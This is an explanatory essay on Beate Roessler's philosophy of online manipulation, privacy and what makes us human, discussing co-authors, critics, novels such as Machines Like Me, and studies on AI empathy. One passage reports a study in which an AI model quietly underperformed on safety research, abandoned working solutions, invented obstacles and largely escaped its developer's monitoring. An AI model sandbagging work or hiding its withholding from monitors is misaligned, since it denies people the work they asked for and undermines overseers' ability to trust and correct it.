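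Hidden influence can lead people towards ends they have not chosen, for example when an online shop rushes a customer into a purchase. It can also lead them to act for reasons that are not really their own, because they cannot weigh or reject an influence they do not know about.

This explains why even well-meant manipulation does harm. If a bad habit someone had fought for years disappeared overnight, he would be happy, but he might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. A friend who secretly brought about the change would have made him healthier but less able to understand himself.

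On this view, manipulation harms even people who would have made the same decision anyway, because it interferes with how they decide. Roessler's argument about secret watching has the same consequence.

The parallel suggests that manipulation harms people mainly by giving someone else a secret part in their decisions, rather than by damaging their ability to think. A cook who puts the cake at eye level by chance affects the diners' choices just as much as a designer who does it on purpose, but only the designer manipulates them, because only the designer is secretly helping to decide what they eat. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum come close to saying this when they write, in a footnote that borrows Kant's language, that manipulators treat people purely as means. If this is right, the wrong can be serious even when the effect on someone's thinking is slight.

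Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum distinguish online manipulation from the social pressures that shape everybody's choices, since an opponent might ask how the two differ. They discuss girls who hear that women are "better suited" to careers outside medicine or engineering. They think this pressure needs a different kind of criticism, because it falls on a whole group and it is often hard to say who benefits. Online manipulators target individuals, using information about each of them, and it is easy to find out who profits.

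Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum accept that manipulation may not always be wrong, since it might be the only way to save someone's life. They worry more about manipulation that becomes so common that people stop remarking on it. Political manipulation also threatens democracy, because elections are supposed to register decisions citizens have made for themselves.

### What the authors propose

Susser and colleagues propose four remedies and expect some European readers to find them moderate. Governments should limit the collection of personal data, as the European Union's data protection regulation began to do in 2018. The public should stop accepting personalisation as a sufficient reason for collecting data, because a firm that can tailor its service to each customer can also tailor its prices. Users need to understand who is trying to influence them, how and why. Finally, the rules should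 fit the setting and be stricter about hidden influence in elections than in shopping.

Roessler, Susser and Nissenbaum expect little from ordinary privacy notices, because a short notice leaves out what matters and a complete one overwhelms the reader. In the longer article they add that individuals cannot resist influences they are unaware of, and that regulators should begin with the few powerful companies that control the tools. Beginning with those companies looks like the most practical of their suggestions, since an inspector could examine how a company selects and times its messages without having to prove what influenced any particular user.

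### Can manipulation happen in the open?

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *(Online) manipulation* (2021) that manipulation need not be hidden. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous, and over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel guilty. She cancels the trip. Her father hid nothing, but he seems to have manipulated her.

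Klenk adds a digital case. Zaire, an expert in online marketing who had not planned to have children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they are appearing and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts.

Other philosophers had put forward examples like Janice's before Klenk, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum had already replied to them. In the policy article, they suspect that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. In the longer article, they argue that someone who knows about the pressure either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it but gives in, and so is moved by bad reasons.

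The reply about failed concealment applies to some guilt trips, since a father may well hope that his daughter will mistake a calculated performance for worry. But it does not cover a father who is sincerely frightened, thinks she ought to feel guilty and says so. For that case Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum need their other reply, which fits badly with their account of persuasion. They describe persuasion as offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate, and as almost always acceptable. A weekend of guilt hardly matches that description, even if Janice could have resisted.

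Zaire's case raises a different doubt, about Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's claim that once people know about an influence, it becomes one more thing for them to weigh. Sometimes people know about an influence and it still works on them. The three partly concede this when they discuss privacy notices, writing that merely telling people about manipulation does not neutralise it.

Klenk also objects to making manipulation depend on whether the concealment succeeds. A car salesman who flatters a customer's pride does the same thing whether or not the customer sees through him, so it seems odd for the customer's alertness to determine whether he is a manipulator. The longer article largely answers this objection, because in it Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum judge a practice by what the influencer is trying to do.

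Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do something and does not care whether the method shows that person a reason to do it. This definition covers Janice's father and the baby advertisements. It also covers much ordinary selling, which Klenk accepts because he does not think manipulation is always bad.

The two definitions probably classify Uber's reminders differently. If Uber sends them only to keep drivers on the road, they are manipulative on Klenk's view, however obvious their purpose. For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, they are open pressure, and a critic has to object to them on other grounds. Their narrower definition captures the particular complaint of people who discover that someone has secretly been steering them, but it doesn't properly account for open pressure.

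*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. Some participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. This is good evidence that hidden influence is not especially powerful when a chatbot argues about policy, though the finding may not extend to influence that reaches an insecure teenager at a bad moment. The experiment does not settle whether covert persuasion wrongs people, because on the 2019 account a company that ran such a chatbot would be engaging in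 a manipulative practice even if hardly anyone changed their mind.

### Later projects in Amsterdam

Roessler continued this work with colleagues in the Netherlands. In 2019 she, the legal scholar Natali Helberger and the communication scholar Claes de Vreese received a grant from NWO, the Dutch research council, for a project called "Saving Democracy in the Digital Age". An older University of Amsterdam profile also lists her on the team of an NWO project called "Political Microtargeting: Safeguarding Public Values", which is probably the same one. Political microtargeting means using personal data to send different messages to small groups of voters. It was a natural next subject, since Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum had called in their 2019 articles for the strongest response to hidden influence in politics.

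Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum thanked Marijn Sax for comments on *Online Manipulation*. In 2021 Sax completed a dissertation at Amsterdam, *Between empowerment and manipulation*, on the ethics and regulation of commercial health apps. People install such apps to gain more control over their health, but the companies behind them also need to make a profit. Klenk raises a similar problem about the meditation app Headspace, whose reminders might help users see a reason to meditate or merely keep them using the app.

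Roessler was also a founding member of the university's Platform for the Ethics and Politics of Technology. She joined the consortium Public Values in the Algorithmic Society, which NWO funds through Gravitation, its programme for large, long-term research collaborations. Her University of Amsterdam page still listed her as a member after she retired in 2025.

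## Being human among machines: the volume with Valerie Steeves

Roessler's next large project moved from manipulation to the much broader question of what digital technology might do to human beings as such. Cambridge University Press published the result, Roessler and Steeves's *Being Human in the Digital World*, in November 2025, ten months after her chair ended. It is free to read online.

Her co-editor, Valerie Steeves, is a professor of criminology at the University of Ottawa who studies how new technologies affect human rights. According to the University of Ottawa's *Valerie Steeves*, she tracked young people's use of new media from 2004 to 2020 for the Young Canadians in a Wired World project. She also leads the eQuality Project, which examines how online commercial profiling affects children's identities and relationships. Her current research includes the effects of AI on young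 people's education and social lives, according to the Childhood, Law & Policy Network's *Dr Valerie Steeves*. Roessler argues mostly from concepts and examples, so Steeves brought empirical evidence that is scarce in Roessler's own work.

The book took years to prepare. The legal scholar Julie Cohen already listed her chapter as forthcoming in it when she posted *Doughnut Privacy* in February 2023 (Cohen, 2023). Susser was still revising his draft more than a year later, since it cites an open letter from May 2024.

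### What the editors asked

Roessler and Steeves asked their contributors how people change, individually and as a society, when digital technologies alter the basic conditions of their lives. They also wanted concepts that would help people understand and resist these conditions. In their introduction, they place the book between two schools of thought.

Posthumanists want to give up the traditional idea of the human being. They argue that when European humanists spoke of "man" they meant white men, and that the idea helped justify excluding everyone else. They also reject sharp divisions, such as those between humans and animals or humans and machines. Donna Haraway's cyborg, a mixture of organism and machine, is their best-known image.

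Transhumanists such as Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil want to keep the human being but radically improve it. They hope that technology will extend people's lives, increase their intelligence and perhaps one day abolish death. Roessler and Steeves object that transhumanists see the body mainly as an obstacle and treat relationships with other people as an optional part of a good life.

Their answer to the posthumanists resembles Roessler's answer to the feminist critics of privacy. In both cases she accepts that people used a concept to oppress others, but denies that this is a reason to drop it. Human rights depend on some idea of the human, and the people the old idea excluded have a particular interest in a better one. This defence is reasonable, but every contributor to the book shares it, and a convinced posthumanist would have tested it harder.

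The editors grant that the transhumanists have a point too, since doctors already use technology to overcome human weaknesses. They leave open how far this should go, and ask "what's so good about being human" that people would want to hold on to it.

### The other chapters

The first of the book's three parts is about the kind of person technology companies have in mind. David Murakami Wood finds in the marketing material for smart cities an entrepreneurial, libertarian "platform human" whose every need the city's technology meets. This part also includes Roessler's own chapter and one by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale on machines that imitate emotion.

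The second part is about living with systems that read and predict people. Steeves writes on young people's online communities, and Azadeh Akbari uses poetry to describe what migrants and other marginalised people experience at digitised borders. Nissenbaum, with Margot Hanley and Solon Barocas, examines what it means to make people machine-readable. Older computer systems forced people into fixed categories, such as by making callers press 1 for sales or 2 for support. Newer systems let callers speak freely and work out what they want. This is more comfortable for callers, but the system's owners still decide what it is designed to find out about them.

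The third part is about policy. Cohen adapts the doughnut model from sustainable economics to the balance between surveillance and privacy. The original model sets both a minimum and a maximum for resource use. Susser, who had moved to Cornell University according to Roessler and Steeves's *Contributors* (2025), asks what critics mean when they say digital platforms exploit people.

In *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, Susser defines wrongful exploitation as taking advantage of someone in an unfair or degrading way. It can be done openly. If a traveller in the desert offers a lost and thirsty hiker a bottle of water for $1,000, the hiker understands the offer and may be right to accept it, but the traveller still treats the hiker's desperation as a business opportunity. This definition covers the open pressure that the 2019 account of manipulation leaves out. A critic of Uber's earnings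 reminders could argue that the company takes advantage of drivers who have no other work, even though the drivers can see what it is doing.

### From programmable robots to predictable people

Roessler's chapter on robots and human vulnerability grew out of her 2021 essay *Was bedeutet es, in der digitalen Gesellschaft zu leben?* ("What does it mean to live in the digital society?"), which contains an early version of its argument. The essay is based on a talk she gave, apparently by video or telephone, at the close of a graduate research programme in Passau. She had also spoken at the programme's opening in 2012.

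In the German essay she distinguishes two ways of criticising technology. What she calls ethical-political criticism, which includes all her earlier writing on the subject, measures technology against values such as freedom, privacy and democracy. What she calls anthropological criticism starts from an idea of what human beings are. She wants it to supplement the first kind, because she thinks some worries are hard to express in terms of freedom or equality. One can object that programming people violates their freedom, but it is less clear what freedom has to do with people falling ill and dying.

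One of her examples is the Quantified Self movement, whose members record their sleep, steps and moods, and whose motto had given her the title of her 2013 article on lifelogs. For Roessler, knowing oneself includes reflecting on who one wants to be, and measurements cannot do that for a person. Her other example is companies that predict what their customers will do online, which she compares to programming. This comparison is weaker, because a waiter who can predict a regular customer's order has not programmed anybody, and Roessler grants that people could hardly live together if they were completely unpredictable. Prediction comes closer to programming when a company uses it to steer the customer, but the older objection to manipulation already applies to that case.

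The 2025 chapter opens with the remark that newspapers, including serious ones, report almost daily that AI will eliminate humans or is about to become more intelligent than they are. Roessler gives no opinion in the chapter on whether AI might do either. She turns to a hope expressed by the economist Alessandro Acquisti and his colleagues, that technology can influence people's behaviour without altering human nature, and asks what that nature would be.

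### The robot who cannot lie

She approaches the question through Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me* (2019). It is set in an alternative 1982 in which the computer scientist Alan Turing is still alive and the first human-like robots, twelve Adams and thirteen Eves, have gone on sale. Charlie Friend spends an inheritance on an Adam. Following the manual, he has to set traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability between one and ten, which makes him uncomfortable. He shares the task with his neighbour Miranda, who becomes his girlfriend and later sleeps with Adam. Adam discovers that Miranda has lied about something in her past. He cannot tolerate a lie, so he decides to inform the police, and Charlie destroys him.

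Roessler contrasts Charlie with Adam to identify the characteristics of a human being. People have bodies that can be hurt, and they know that they will die. They depend on each other and only partly understand themselves. They also arrive in the world without a program, and often cannot cope with it.

Some of the novel's Adams and Eves kill themselves, which is a difficulty for this reading. Roessler says this unsettles readers because suicide seems a very human act. She attributes the robots' suicides to a program error, but in a passage she quotes, McEwan's Turing says that the robots despaired because they could not understand people. If he is right, calling the suicides an error assumes the difference between robots and humans that the novel was supposed to help her find.

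Turing also explains in the novel that nobody yet knows how to teach a machine to lie, because nobody could write a rule for the small lie that spares a friend embarrassment. Roessler discusses this point and describes lying as a creative way of following rules.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it was presented as research on making AI more capable. Staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but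 OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

This counts against treating Adam's honesty as typical of machines, though it is not a white lie and tells us little about whether a machine could be tactful. Roessler's argument can survive without that contrast because it depends much more on vulnerability. In McEwan's novel, Charlie and Miranda fear a robot that will reveal everything. The practical worry is now nearly the opposite, since OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed what its model was withholding.

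### "Human" as a thick concept

A list of human features does not explain why anyone should care about them. To explain this, Roessler treats "human" as what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling an act cruel, for example, describes the act and gives a reason against it. Similarly, someone who recognises another being as human is responding to facts about that being and acquires a reason to respect it and protect it where it is vulnerable.

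Her evidence comes from cases where people withheld the word "human". She cites Richard Rorty's essay on human rights, which describes how Serbs refused to call Bosnian Muslims human during the Balkan wars, and Sylvia Wynter's open letter about the Los Angeles police, who used the code "no humans involved" for cases with black victims. These people knew which species their victims belonged to. They avoided the word because using it would have committed them to a certain respect, which is good evidence that the word carries an evaluation.

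It is less clear which facts about humans the concept depends on. Vulnerability and finiteness don't distinguish humans from other animals, since dogs also suffer and die. Self-reflection might, but newborn babies don't have it and people with severe dementia may have lost much of it, and both groups are among those who most need the protection the concept should give. Roessler can reply that she is not offering a checklist. Biology is part of her concept, though not all of it, and a baby has human relationships from birth. This answer seems right about how people use the word "human", but it makes moral status depend much more on belonging to the species and to a human community, and less on the vulnerability she puts at the centre.

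Her criticism of other philosophers is similarly loose. Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek argue that technology always shapes how people experience the world, much as spectacles do. Roessler agrees, but complains that they cannot say at what point this mixing of people and technology becomes dangerous. She does not say exactly where that point is either, but she offers a vocabulary for debating it and thinks a democratic public should hold that debate.

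### Can a robot care?

Engineers are developing robots for elderly people and people with dementia, including some that are pleasant to hug and speak sympathetically. Roessler distinguishes two senses of care. Instrumental care means performing tasks, such as bringing medicine or lifting a patient out of bed. Intentional care also involves concern for the patient, and she thinks the experience of being cared for depends on it. In her view, robots can provide instrumental care but not intentional care, "at least not at this moment."

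She supports this with two claims that she does not properly separate. The technical claim is that emotions are too complex for anyone to translate into data in the foreseeable future. The other, about the nature of care, is that a machine performing the right actions is still not caring for anybody.

The technical claim is less convincing now. Roessler relies partly on a 2019 article about how unconvincing robots' facial expressions were. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests, with questions such as what a person in a given situation is likely to feel, or how best to handle someone else's anger. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original studies of these tests. Answering a written test is easier than responding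 to a crying patient, and it is harder to build a ​face than to produce a sentence. Even so, much of what people know about emotions can evidently be learned from data.

None of this shows that the models feel anything. Roessler says that emotions have an experiential quality as well as a cognitive one. A person can correctly identify grief in a stranger without sharing it or caring about it, as a skilled con artist may do. So a perfect score would not affect her second claim.

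*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) bears more closely on what patients want. Across nine studies, more than 6,000 participants received sympathetic replies written by AI. They found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. This fits Roessler's view that people value the concern behind the words. But it also means that whether patients feel cared for depends on what they believe, and they can be wrong, so a man with dementia who mistakes a robot for his nurse may feel entirely looked after.

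Roessler would presumably still say that he is missing something, and the work on manipulation gives her a reason. If the robot was designed to be mistaken for a person, the manufacturer is secretly exploiting his confusion, however well the robot performs. Neither study was designed to answer whether a machine could ever be concerned about someone, which depends on what kinds of things can have minds. Roessler's hedges about "the time being" suit the technical claim. But if care in the full sense requires a being that can itself be hurt, as her emphasis on vulnerability suggests, better engineering of the usual kind would not help, and she would need to argue for that directly.

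### The uncanny valley and where to use robots

People generally like robots more the more human they look, but many find a robot disturbing when it looks almost human. The feeling goes away if they can no longer tell the robot from a person. On a graph of people's reactions, this dip looks like a valley, hence the name "uncanny valley".

Roessler traces the unease to vulnerability. When people expose their weaknesses, they assume they are doing so to another human, and an almost-human machine disturbs that assumption. She illustrates the confusion with Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a party guest wonders aloud whether to treat the robot Klara as a visitor or as a vacuum cleaner. Readers feel hurt on Klara's behalf, although they know that she can break down but not fall ill.

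This may explain some of the unease, but Roessler puts two different things into the uncanny valley. Someone looking at a stiff robot face usually knows that it is a robot and dislikes it anyway. Someone phoning a company may hear a perfectly natural voice and have no idea whether it belongs to a person. On the graph, that voice has already passed the valley. Her explanation fits the phone call much better than the face. The remedies also differ, because a company can tell callers that they are talking to a machine, but telling people that a creepy robot is a robot doesn't make it less creepy.

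At the end of the chapter, Roessler asks whether robots should work as carers, teachers, traffic officers, police officers or supermarket cashiers. She gives no verdict on any of these jobs. Instead, she proposes describing what happens between people in each setting, using thick concepts such as care and respect, and then considering what would be lost if a robot did the job. She finds robots least troubling where they do not affect anyone's particular vulnerabilities.

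A supermarket cashier may be the only person an old man who lives alone speaks to all day. Describing his shopping trip reveals this in a way that defining the human being would not, which is a fair argument for Roessler's method. But the description doesn't establish what the supermarket should do about him, or how his loss compares with the convenience of everyone else in the queue.
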